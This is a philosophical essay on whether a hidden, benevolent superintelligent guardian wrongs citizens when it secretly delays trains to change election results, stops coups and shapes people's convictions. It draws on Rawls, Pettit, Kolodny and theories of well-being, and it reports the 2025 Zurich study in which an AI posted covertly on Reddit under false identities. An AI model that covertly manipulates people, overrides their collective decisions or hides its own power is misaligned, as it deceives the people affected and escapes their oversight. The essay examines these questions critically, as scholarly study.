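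The reference to unawareness does not cover the guarded citizens, because their mistake is the opposite of the deferential wife's. She underrates the status she has, while the midwife knows her status and overrates the power that comes with it. Hill's servile people let others violate their rights at will or waive them too readily, but the midwife uses her rights at every election. Hill also came to think that the account did not fit every failure of self-respect, because it leaves out failures of what Darwall called appraisal self-respect, such as the cook's.

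Hill was developing Kant's idea that people have a duty to respect themselves. Stark (1997), in *The Rationality of Valuing Oneself*, explains that for Kant, people who fail in this duty do so deliberately or by deceiving themselves. Examples include flattering others, begging and accepting unnecessary favours. The guarded citizens have accepted many favours, some of them unnecessary, but they cannot grovel to a guardian they do not know exists. Stark finds it implausible that all such failures are deliberate or self-deceived, and a shaping guardian illustrates one reason to agree. It could raise children to believe sincerely that they counted for less than others, without any deliberate failure or self-deception on their part.

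Hill's work on lying applies more directly to the guardian. *Autonomy and benevolent lies* (Hill, 2012) asks why kind lies still seem objectionable when they break no promise and nobody expects them to cause harm. According to *A Time to Lie* (2011), Hill's answer is that respecting people's autonomy involves giving them a realistic picture of their situation, however rosy or bleak. A hidden guardian fails to do this. But this objection is to how the guardian treats people, and someone can be wronged without being harmed, so it does not establish that the midwife's self-respect is damaged.

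### A loss in the institutions

A follower of Rawls can reply that a guardian that picks the president reduces the social bases of self-respect, whether or not anyone's feelings change. Similarly, a family whose smoke alarm has no battery lacks the protection they paid for, even if they sleep soundly for thirty years, never have a fire and never test the alarm.

This reply needs no controversial theory of harm, and it explains why keeping the secret perfectly does not settle whether the country is just. Its weakness is that the social bases of self-respect seem to matter because they support self-respect. If the midwife has all the self-respect she needs, it is unclear why she should care that one support is missing.

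Rawls could answer that a just society owes people their fair share of primary goods whatever they manage to do with them. For example, a contented man who never votes still has a complaint if an official removes his name from the voter register. This is a good answer, but it changes the charge against the guardian to one that the midwife received less than justice requires, which can be true even if her self-respect was not harmed.

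### The experience machine

The best-known argument against the experience requirement comes from Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Nozick imagined a machine that could stimulate people's brains to give them any experiences they liked. A woman floating in a tank might believe she was writing a great novel, with no memory of entering the tank. Nozick was confident that most people would refuse to plug in for life.

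Nozick's experience machine challenges hedonism, the view that only pleasure is good for us and only pain is bad, and every other theory on which well-being consists entirely of mental states. Hawkins (2016), in *The Experience Machine and the Experience Requirement*, calls any such theory "experientialism". When Sigmund Freud was dying, he preferred thinking clearly in pain to taking drugs that dulled his mind. An experientialist can approve of this choice by counting clear thought as a valuable experience. But the machine could supply that experience too, so this view faces the same challenge as hedonism.

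Hawkins argues that refusing to plug into Nozick's experience machine does not show that experientialism is false, because people may refuse for reasons unconnected with their own good. They may fear that the machine will break down, or prefer the life they already have. Nozick told readers to assume that nobody else needed their help, but other motives remain. Hawkins would refuse because of a desire to know what happens to loved ones, and would want to know this whether or not the knowledge was personally beneficial.

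The woman in the tank feels strong self-respect but has almost no warrant for it, because there is no novel. The midwife's case is very different, because the children and colleagues are real and she did the work. If the tank seems bad because nearly everything in it is false, we can infer little from that about a life in which one large political belief is false. The cook is a little closer to the woman in the tank, but her law exists and most of its votes were hers.

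### Undiscovered betrayal

Cases of ordinary deception are better comparisons. In his essay "Death" (1970), the American philosopher Thomas Nagel discussed a man whose friends betray him but who never suffers from it because he never finds out. Nagel thought the betrayal was still a misfortune for him. He argued that discovering a betrayal makes us unhappy because being betrayed is already bad, whether or not we discover it.

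If this is right, the anger citizens would feel on reading the guardian's records might be a response to something already bad for them. But people can be angry about things that did them no harm, so their anger would need to be justified. A friend's betrayal also involves ill will, which the guardian does not have. The closest match to Nagel's friends in the example is the committee, whose members greeted a family politely in the street while they were ready to disenfranchise it. The guardian did not create this ill will, but it helped to hide it.

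In *Normative Ethics* (1998), Shelly Kagan described a businessman who dies happy, believing that he had a loving wife, devoted children, a successful firm and the respect of his community. In fact, his wife was unfaithful, his children and the community were using him, and his partner was stealing from the firm. Another man has the same experiences, but his beliefs are true. Most philosophers expect us to say that the second man had the better life.

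The idea of warranted self-respect explains this judgment well, because the first man was wrong about almost everything that made him think well of himself. The appeal to institutions explains much less, because a wife's infidelity is not part of the basic structure of society, and so the businessman may have had every social basis of self-respect that Rawls had in mind.

### The hedonist's reply

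Hedonists can answer that our intuitions about such cases are unreliable. Weijers (2017) argues in *Has the deceived businessman been deceiving philosophers?* that these intuitions draw on our past experience of deception. We know only of affairs that came out, and these usually ended badly. We accept the stipulation that the businessman will never find out, but still feel uneasy, as if he might. We also find it hard to believe that his experiences were identical to the undeceived man's, because a wife who is deceiving her husband might hug him slightly less tenderly. And we may think less of him for being so easily fooled, which is a judgment about his character and not his well-being.

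Weijers also thinks the comparison is unfair because choosing the honest life involves no loss of pleasure. Suppose someone is 95 per cent confident that only experiences matter. Both lives contain 100 units of pleasure, and if the other theories are right, not being deceived is worth another 20. The expected value of the honest life is then 100 + 0.05 × 20 = 101, against 100 for the deceived one. She should choose the honest life even though she is nearly certain that honesty adds nothing. But if the deceived life contained two more units of pleasure, its value would be 102, and she should choose that instead. The figures are invented, and comparing values across theories in this way is controversial, but they show why a preference for the honest life is weak evidence against hedonism.

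To make the comparison fairer, Weijers describes Jenny, an atheist who loves discussing the case against religion with her husband, Fred. Fred becomes a believer but hides every trace of it and continues the conversations for her sake. His faith makes him more attentive, so Jenny is happier, and both die in a balloon accident before she can find out. In another version of her life, Fred never becomes religious, and Jenny is less happy but not deceived. It is much less obvious that this second life is better for her.

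Like Fred, the guardian means well, leaves no evidence and makes people's lives happier. If Jenny was better off with Fred's secret, the midwife may have been better off with the guardian's. However, Fred hid only his own beliefs, which Jenny had no right to control, whereas the guardian hid a decision that was partly the midwife's to make.

The point about honesty that sacrifices nothing can also count against the guardian. If the guardian could protect the country just as well without deceiving anyone, it should do so, even if it is 95 per cent sure that undiscovered deception is harmless. It can justify the secret only by showing that openness would deprive the citizens of something, such as peace or their sense of equal standing.

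The hedonist's reply weakens the evidence from Kagan's case without proving the experience requirement. Our intuitions may reflect both the risk of discovery and the betrayal itself, and we cannot determine from thought experiments how much each contributes. Petersen (2008), in *What is it for a Life to go Well (or Badly)?*, likewise doubts that the businessman's case supports Wayne Sumner's theory of welfare. Sumner holds that well-being depends on experience that meets an information requirement and an autonomy requirement. On such a theory, the steered citizens' contentment might count for less because they are misinformed, and that of the shaped citizens because the guardian formed their values.

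### Citizens who die without finding out

The main theories of well-being differ over which citizens the guardian harmed. Hedonists consider only pleasure and pain. On desire-based theories, a person's life goes well to the extent that she actually gets what she wants, rather than merely believing that she has. Objective-list theories say that certain things are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them, often including knowledge, achievement, friendship and autonomy. The table applies these theories to four citizens who die without learning of the guardian.

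| | Hedonism | Desire-based theory | Objective list |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The midwife, whose vote it overrode** | No harm | Harm if she wanted her vote to count | Some loss of knowledge and autonomy |
| **The cook, who won with its help** | Harm from the failed pension campaign | Harm if she wanted to win unaided | A real achievement, but smaller than she thought |
| **The postman, whose plan it defeated** | Harm from his shame | Harm, because he wanted the plan to pass | Loss of an achievement |
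| **The general, whose convictions it shaped** | No harm | Little or none | Loss of autonomy |

These are harms in particular respects, and the guardian may have done each person more good than harm overall. The midwife wanted a self-governing country, but she also wanted her grandchildren to grow up in peace. If her wish for peace was much stronger, she could have gained more than she lost under a desire-based theory. The same could be true under an objective list theory that includes health and friendship, since a civil war would have destroyed much of both.

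Desire-based theories have an awkward time explaining why people want not to be deceived. Weijers argues that the desire is either arbitrary or based on something that seems valuable. Satisfying arbitrary desires often does people no good, and if the desire is based on something that seems valuable, defenders of the theory should say what that is. The midwife's wish to govern herself is hardly arbitrary, since she has followed politics and voted all her life. But explaining why it matters more than a passing whim comes close to saying that self-government is good in itself, and so might belong on an objective list.

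The general is the hardest case for a desire-based theory. He wants to live as a loyal officer under a just constitution, and he gets what he wants because the guardian gave him desires it could satisfy. Nagel's example of a man with a brain injury seems relevant. The man was intelligent, but the injury leaves him as contented as a well-fed baby. His remaining desires are all easy to satisfy, yet most people think something terrible has happened to him. The general has lost far less, since he still reasons, commands troops and cares about justice. A theory based only on the general's present desires cannot count even this smaller loss, and an objective list can do so only if it includes autonomy.

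### How people react when they find out

Surveys on the experience machine have found less agreement than Nozick expected. In a survey Weijers published in 2014, 84 per cent of those who considered a version of Nozick's choice preferred reality. Another version was about a stranger who had already spent half his life in a machine without knowing it. This removed the influence of familiarity and the reader's own stake in the choice, and respondents then divided almost evenly.

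In "If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?" (2010), Felipe De Brigard reversed Nozick's scenario by asking people to imagine learning that their whole life so far had been a simulation, which they could stay in or leave. When he told them that they were really prisoners in a maximum-security prison, 87 per cent chose to stay. Half chose to stay when told they would wake up as a multimillionaire artist in Monaco, and 46 per cent did when given no details about their real life. If contact with reality outweighed everything else, far more people should have left. Hawkins does not think these results show whether experientialism is true, because someone might stay out of habit or love for a simulated family, just as someone might refuse Nozick's machine out of curiosity.

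De Brigard's question resembles the disclosure test, since it asks whether people would keep a life after learning how someone else had arranged it. But his participants only imagined the discovery and had to choose between whole lives. A citizen who learned about the guardian could keep her friends, her work and her constitution and still demand that the interference end.

Experiments on nudges involve much smaller influences. In "Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged" (2015), George Loewenstein and colleagues asked people to complete a hypothetical advance directive, a form stating what medical care they would want if they became too ill to say. One option on the form was already selected. Some participants learned about this before they chose, while others learned afterwards and could then revise their answers. The preselected option influenced people's choices despite the disclosure. This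 suggests that people do not always reject a choice when they learn that someone steered them towards it. The result is little evidence about self-respect, because the researchers studied choices on a form, and few people's self-respect depends on completing a form without help.

A case from 2025 is closer to the guardian. Over about four months, researchers at the University of Zurich used AI to post more than 1,700 comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people present an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The comments did not disclose that an AI had written them, and in some the AI posed as a rape survivor or a trauma counsellor. According to the researchers' draft, no user had said they suspected an AI. When the forum's moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025, they and many users were angry, Reddit threatened legal action, and the researchers decided not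 to publish their results.

The anger shows that many people object strongly to this treatment when they learn of it. It is also a reason to doubt that citizens would forgive a guardian as soon as they saw its good intentions, since the researchers had defended their study as socially important. But the users who spoke up were not a representative sample, and they had several things to object to, including the false identities and the lack of consent, so their reaction does not measure how much they minded covert influence alone.

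Distress after a discovery does not prove that there was harm before it. A commuter may tremble on learning that the bridge he crossed every day was close to collapse, though it did him no harm while it stood. A calm reaction does not prove that there was no harm, either. A customer may shrug on hearing that her bank overcharged her for ten years, but she still lost the money. If a Reddit user felt humiliated in April by a conversation that she had enjoyed in January, the humiliation was bad for her in April, but Bramble and Nagel disagree about whether she was already worse off in January.

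No survey of feelings could determine whether deception that is never discovered harms self-respect. Researchers could compare people they had deceived, who never found out, with people they had not deceived. If the deception changed nobody's experience, both groups would report the same happiness and self-confidence, as Bramble and Nagel would both have predicted.

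## Paternalism and domination that nobody notices

The guardian may have wronged the midwife even if the experience requirement is correct and it never harmed her. In "Beyond the Harm Principle" (2006), the legal philosopher Arthur Ripstein imagines letting himself into a stranger's home and napping in her bed while she is out. He does not damage the lock, he brings his own sheets and a hairnet, and he leaves the place as clean as he found it. She never finds out. Ripstein thinks he has wronged her anyway, because it is up to her who uses her home and for what.

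Judges have taken a similar view of land. In a case reprinted in *Intentionally Inflicted Physical Harms*, a man went onto someone else's land and claimed it as his own, but marked no trees and cut no bushes. The court held that every unauthorised entry is a trespass and that the law infers some damage from it, even if only trampled grass. That inference suggests the judge was uneasy about a wrong that leaves no trace.

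Friedman (2013) asks about someone who picks the lock of an empty house and wanders around inside without doing any harm. Another reason to punish him may be that people would feel less safe at home if such visits were legal. This reason does not apply to a hidden guardian, since nobody worries about an intruder they have never heard of. Ripstein's reason still applies because it does not depend on anyone's worry.

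A backstop guardian that has never acted resembles Ripstein's intruder in that it has listened to the general's telephone calls, and probably to many other people's. A police officer who did this without a warrant would wrong them even if she never used what she heard. The guardian could avoid this complaint by watching only public events, such as the recount and the movements of army trucks, but it would then miss most plots.

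A steering guardian interferes with something that belongs to the citizens jointly. Passengers who reached the polls too late because of the delayed trains lost their votes. The midwife voted, but the guardian had arranged for her vote not to matter. Nobody owns an election result the way people own a bed, so the comparison is looser, but the guardian still made a decision that belonged to the voters.

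### Paternalism as an insult

Unlike Ripstein's intruder, the guardian acts for other people's good. This may give citizens a further complaint, that it treats them paternalistically. Laws that make motorcyclists wear helmets are a standard example of paternalism. The philosopher Seana Shiffrin holds that paternalism insults people because of the motive behind it. Her definition, quoted by Cornell, in *A Third Theory of Paternalism*, has four parts:

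1. The behaviour aims to affect another person or the sphere that she may legitimately control.
2. It puts the agent's judgment or action in place of hers.
3. It concerns her own interests, or other matters that are legitimately hers to control.
4. The agent acts because it considers its own judgment or ability better than hers in the matter.

On Shiffrin's view, an agent can act paternalistically toward someone without trying to benefit her. For example, a person who takes over someone else's question at an academic discussion, to make sure it is worded properly, may be acting paternalistically. Shiffrin calls paternalism "a special sort of insult to competent, autonomous agents".

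Delaying trains to choose a president fits all four parts. A superintelligence may well be right that its judgment is better than the voters', but it still insults them. Taking over the question was also an insult, even if the person who did it worded it better, because the question was not his.

Stopping a coup does not fit the definition of paternalism well. The officers had no legitimate control over who governs, so the guardian did not take over a decision that was theirs. It did something the other citizens might have done for themselves, but it need not have thought them foolish, since they had not heard of the plot. Cornell cites a similar view that police and military protection is not paternalistic because nobody could be expected to provide it alone.

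Cornell also thinks that solving a coordination problem does not insult anyone. A worker with fixed hours cannot shift her own schedule to get more evening light, so when the government changes everyone's clocks, it does not imply that she is a bad judge of her interests. The bank run was partly a coordination problem, because even a sensible depositor has reason to withdraw her money if she expects others to.

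Jonathan Quong connects paternalism more directly with Rawls. As Turner quotes him, paternalism is presumptively wrong because it denies someone's "moral status as a free and equal citizen". The paternalist acts on a judgment that the other person lacks the capacity to advance her own interests effectively. For Rawls, the capacity to pursue one's own good is part of what makes citizens free and equal, so acting on this judgment treats an adult somewhat like a child. Suppose the guardian foresees that the school cook will lose her pension campaign, and secretly gets the bank to refuse her loan. To protect her house, the guardian has acted on a judgment that she could not be trusted with it.

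Quong's account fits the delayed trains less exactly, because the guardian may trust the voters to run their own lives and doubt only their judgment of what is good for the country. But Rawls thought citizens' standing as equals rested as much on their capacity for a sense of justice as on their ability to run their own lives, so acting on a low opinion of that capacity seems no more respectful.

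Not everyone accepts that paternalism is disrespectful in itself. Turner thinks it suits the distant relationship between a state and its citizens better than the close one between friends. However, citizens will tend to view it unfavourably unless the government communicates the right attitude towards them, and a hidden guardian cannot communicate any. Volberg (2015), in *Implications of Paternalism and Buck-passing*, objects that Quong's account would make impossible demands on us if we have a duty to reduce wrongness in the world. This is a reason not to treat every condescending act as a serious wrong, but taking an election away from thirty million people is far more serious than a condescending remark.

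The secrecy can be paternalistic too, even if the guardian does nothing else. If a backstop guardian hides because it thinks the citizens' pride could not survive the truth, as Susan Calvin guesses about the Machines, it has decided for them what they can bear to know about their own government. If it hides only to avoid attack by a foreign power, its secrecy is not paternalistic in this way.

### An insult without an audience

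If paternalism is wrong because of the insulting message it sends, a guardian that keeps its secret seems to have sent no such message, since an insult normally communicates something to someone and the guardian's actions communicate nothing to the citizens.

This is a particular difficulty for Cornell, who rejects Shiffrin's appeal to motives. In an example Cornell borrows from Judith Thomson, Alfred gives his dying wife what he believes is poison but is in fact the only cure for her illness. His motive is terrible, but it is permissible for him to give it to her. Cornell concludes that motives matter to how we judge the agent, not to whether the act is permissible, and that paternalism is wrong because it expresses that the agent knows better than the other person. A helmet law can express this even if the legislators only wanted to save on hospital bills.

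Cornell could reply that an act's meaning depends on what could justify it, not on whether anyone has noticed it. If citizens read the guardian's records, they would find that the only justification for delaying the trains was that the voters were about to choose badly. Similarly, a letter that calls someone a fool is insulting before she opens it, but it is less clear that she has been insulted if it burns unopened. So on Cornell's theory, the guardian did something with an insulting meaning, but it remains doubtful whether this wronged anyone.

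Shiffrin's view avoids this difficulty, because one person can disrespect another without the other knowing. A doctor who thinks a patient too stupid to choose her own treatment, and secretly swaps her tablets, treats her with contempt whether or not she finds out. Thomson's example still suggests that the doctor's contempt cannot by itself make the act wrong. But we can object to the swap without mentioning contempt, because the doctor made a decision that belonged to the patient, just as Ripstein's intruder decided how the owner's bed would be used. The complaint against the steering guardian is therefore more secure if it concerns who controlled the election rather than what the guardian thought of the voters.

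Secrecy can make paternalism worse. Cornell compares two husbands whose wives work too much. One cancels his wife's Friday meeting, takes her briefcase and steers her out of the office, over her meek protests, for a weekend of sailing. The other never forces his wife to do anything, but he hides her phone, gets their daughter to ring and say she misses her mother, and sometimes fails to pass on messages from work. Cornell finds the second husband more objectionable, although his wife could resist him more easily.

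Cornell thinks the second husband is worse because his constant interference expresses a general lack of respect, while the sailing trip is an isolated act in a marriage that may otherwise be respectful. Cornell does not attribute the difference to deception, since a cafeteria that arranges its food to encourage healthy choices is still paternalistic if it puts up signs saying so. By this standard, a guardian that had steered only once in sixty years might be more like the first husband. But the first husband's wife knows what he is doing and can object, which people steered by a hidden guardian cannot do.

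### Power that nobody has to use

Complaints about paternalism mostly do not apply to a backstop guardian that has never acted and that hides for good reasons. The republican tradition in political philosophy has a complaint that does apply, because it objects to power over people even when nobody uses it. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) traces the idea to ancient Rome, where a slave with a lenient master was still a slave.

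For Pettit, an agent interferes with a choice by removing an option, replacing it, misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. The agent dominates a person if it can interfere more or less at will in her basic liberties, such as speaking freely or moving house. Suppose an employer could sack workers for their political opinions but lets them say what they like at election time. They speak freely only because the employer permits it.

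A power is not dominating if the person subject to it controls its use. A diabetic might give her sister the key to the biscuit tin and tell her to return it only at a day's notice. If the sister then refuses her a biscuit at midnight, the sister is restricting the diabetic's choice, but on the diabetic's instructions. The guarded citizens have never given their guardian any instructions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that many theories of domination share the idea of power without control or limits.

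If the backstop guardian, an AI, can keep the army's trucks from starting, it can probably also stop ambulances, silence a newspaper or make a ballot box disappear. It has never wanted to, but only its own will prevents it, so by Pettit's standard it dominates all thirty million citizens, even though none of them has ever seen it. *Relations of Inferiority and Structural Domination* (Icardi, 2025) explains that, for republicans, a gentle giant who could overpower a whole community dominates it even if he prefers to live on a nearby hill.

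Pettit holds that someone can be dominated without knowing it, and that if she finds out later, she will recognise that she was badly placed all along. The citizens' ignorance therefore does not rule out domination by the guardian. The dominating agent must know about its power, as the guardian does.

Pettit's test for whether people have enough protection from one another is whether they can look each other in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. Among themselves, the guarded citizens seem to pass easily. The midwife does not fear the general, and she has good reason not to if the courts would protect her from him. Neither of them fears the guardian, but only because they have not heard of it, and Pettit's test concerns whether people have good reason to be afraid, not whether they feel afraid. Someone who knew everything about the country would see that both of them depend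 on the guardian's good will.

Pettit separates the worry that an agent will interfere from the worry that it has the power to interfere. The first matters less as interference becomes less likely, but the second remains however unlikely interference is. A defender might reply that there is no good reason to fear an agent that is certain to behave well, but this answers only the first worry. Not every imaginable danger is a form of domination, though. A country with a guardian is already dominated, while a country where someone might build one next year faces only the possibility of domination.

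Steering adds to this. Pettit thinks people who lose a political decision should have good reason to see the loss as tough luck, not as the work of a hostile or indifferent will. The postman's defeat was not tough luck in this sense, because the guardian arranged it. Pettit also wants laws to protect people from their neighbours, because good will alone is not enough. When the guardian stopped the bill against the religious minority, its members escaped their neighbours' power but remained under the guardian's.

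*Digital Domination* (2025) applies republican ideas to existing technology, arguing that algorithms can influence what people think without their noticing and can give company executives and foreign parties power over elections. A shaping guardian has the same kind of power on a larger scale, though with better intentions than we can usually expect from those who try to influence elections.

Some writers doubt that domination by a kind superintelligence would be so bad. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, compares it with living under God. Many religious people believe an all-powerful being could interfere with them at any moment, and do not consider this a misfortune. But they usually think God made them and could not turn out to be bad, and they know whom they are trusting. An AI's good will depends on how someone built it, and the citizens had no chance to decide whether to trust it.

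The structural account of domination that Icardi takes from Dorothea Gädeke also counts less clearly against the guardian. On this account, one person dominates another only if his power over her has a lasting basis in the structure of society, as a man's power over a woman may have where sexist norms protect him. A mugger with a gun therefore does not dominate everyone he could shoot in a park. The guardian's power has lasted, and it works through networks on which the whole country relies. But no social norm ranks the guardian above the citizens, because nobody knows it exists.

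### Whether an AI can be a superior

In *The Pecking Order* (2023), Niko Kolodny argues that worries about domination are better understood as worries about inferiority. According to Wilson's 2024 review of the book, Kolodny holds that people have claims against standing below others in a social hierarchy, which consists of inequalities in power, authority or regard. Not every such inequality is objectionable. For example, a flight attendant may give a passenger orders, but only about a few things and only until the plane lands.

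An AI guardian seems to escape this complaint. Kolodny (2025), in *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation*, repeats that only natural individuals can be inferior or superior to each other. On this view, a citizen under an AI's power would not have a superior, just as a sailor caught in a storm does not.

It is not obvious that the restriction should cover a superintelligence. Pettit reports that Kolodny thinks ranking a person below a collective body such as a state would be a kind of category mistake. But a superintelligence could have a single point of view and hold a conversation, so it makes more sense to compare a person with a superintelligence than with a ministry. On the other hand, Kolodny traces our dislike of subordination partly to the pecking orders of other social animals. An AI has no place in that history, and a hidden one has no relationship with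 the citizens that they could recognise.

Kolodny's view supports a much stronger objection to any people who control the guardian. *What's Wrong with Social Hierarchy* (Sharp 2023) quotes Kolodny as saying that the state is, "when the robes and badges are stripped away, other people". If three engineers can tell the guardian what to do, the citizens are subordinate to three people with enormous power, like the public in Tegmark's story of the Omegas.

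Readers of Kolodny disagree about whether the citizens would have to know this. Pettit takes Kolodny to mean that people are subordinate only if they are aware of someone's greater power, so the engineers could avoid making anyone their inferior by keeping quiet. Valliere, in *Hierarchy and Anarchy*, cites a passage of the book to support a different conclusion, that people who discovered a hidden relation of inferiority would still complain about the time before the discovery. This seems more plausible, since a woman who learned that her neighbour had secretly run the country for twenty years would object to all twenty.

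### Benevolent absolutism with elections

In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), Rawls described benevolent absolutisms, which honour human rights but are not well-ordered because they deny their members a meaningful role in political decisions. But a society without equal votes could still be what he called decent, as long as it consulted its different groups and its officials took dissent seriously and answered it.

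The guarded country has free elections, so it does not look like any kind of absolutism. Whether its citizens have a meaningful role under a steering guardian depends on how much their votes decide. Suppose the country has held fifteen presidential elections in sixty years, and the guardian changed the result of two. The voters decided the other thirteen, but the guardian was ready to change those too, and let the results stand because it could accept the winners.

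If the guardian would block only a candidate who was about to abolish elections, the voters still decide about taxes, schools and nearly everything else. Their role is meaningful, though smaller than they think. A constitutional court that bans a party limits voters in a similar way, but it gives its reasons, and the voters can amend the constitution. If the guardian also chooses between parties that differ only over the minimum income, the voters have little left to decide, and the country is very close to a benevolent absolutism that holds elections.

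On Kolodny's account of popular control, as Wilson explains it, the people must be able to determine who holds office, constrain or overrule officials, and get officials to follow their directions. A guardian that picks the president directly takes away the first kind of control. It also weakens the other two, because the people can direct their officials but not the guardian, which decides whether those officials succeed.

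Not all steering has this effect. Kolodny allows representatives to change voters' minds by rational argument, though not by deception or manipulation. The accurate cost estimate that helped the cook's law through parliament fits this rule, even if its source was hidden. Kolodny also accepts that representatives might follow their own judgment if voters had clearly elected them to do so. An AI that openly stood for election on those terms might qualify, but a hidden guardian has never stood for election.

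The bill against the religious minority is the hardest case. If the voters wanted it, the guardian defeated their will to protect equal liberty. Kolodny accepts that a decision against the people's will can be right, but denies that it is democratic. Under Rawls's principles the bill was unjust however many people supported it, so the minority could hardly complain that the guardian stopped it. But the voters could complain that no court or parliament had stopped it in a way they could examine and answer.

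### A guardian as a natural safeguard

A defender of the guardian can say that all these objections treat it as a ruler, when a guardian that only prevents catastrophe is more like a feature of the landscape. Suppose a river that floods every autumn has kept out a hostile army for centuries, and nobody in the country has realised that it protects them. The river does not insult the citizens, rank above them or take away their votes. They govern themselves, and would be no freer if the river dried up and the army crossed.

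This answers two of the charges against a backstop guardian. The citizens make every political decision themselves, so the guardian does not rule as a benevolent absolutism does. Stopping a coup also does not show disrespect for anyone's judgment about their own affairs. If the guardian has never acted, the citizens deserve full credit for their conduct, as Jones does in Frankfurt's example.

The comparison to a river does not yet answer the charge of domination, because a river has no will. A superintelligence with free access to the country's networks could decide to harm people because it dislikes their president. Even though it only ever wants to prevent catastrophes, it still has the power to do such harm.

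Pettit's distinction between two kinds of agent can repair the defence. Some agents can work out a new plan for almost any situation, as a local council does when it looks for ways to reduce danger to the public. Others have ready-made plans for a few situations, like lifesavers who know what to do if a swimmer has cramp or a current carries her out to sea. The lifesavers would dominate people at the beach if they had unlimited power to decide who was fit to swim, but the power to rescue drowning swimmers does not include that. Pettit also compares good laws to antibodies, which make a person immune just by being in her blood, whether or not she knows about them.

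A guardian could be limited to blocking one specific threat. Suppose the builders of every army truck had secretly fitted a device that cuts the engine near a counting centre on election night, unless the electoral court has sent for the army. The device doesn't listen to phone calls, and it can't lose a ballot box or be reprogrammed. It dominates no one, because nobody has a basic liberty to drive soldiers into a counting centre against the court's wishes. Citizens might be annoyed that nobody had told them, but they would have little reason to think they had been living under a hidden ruler.

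The defence therefore succeeds for a backstop guardian whose power is as narrow as its purpose. It fails for the superintelligence in the example, even if it had never acted, and fails completely for guardians that steer elections or shape convictions. But the narrow device is easy to defeat, because the plotters could avoid it by taking a bus. To stop them, a guardian would have to watch more people and be able to interfere with more of what they do. The better it became at preventing catastrophes that nobody had planned for, the less it would resemble a river. Its defender could still argue that avoiding a civil war justifies some domination, but that would be an argument for accepting a ruler.
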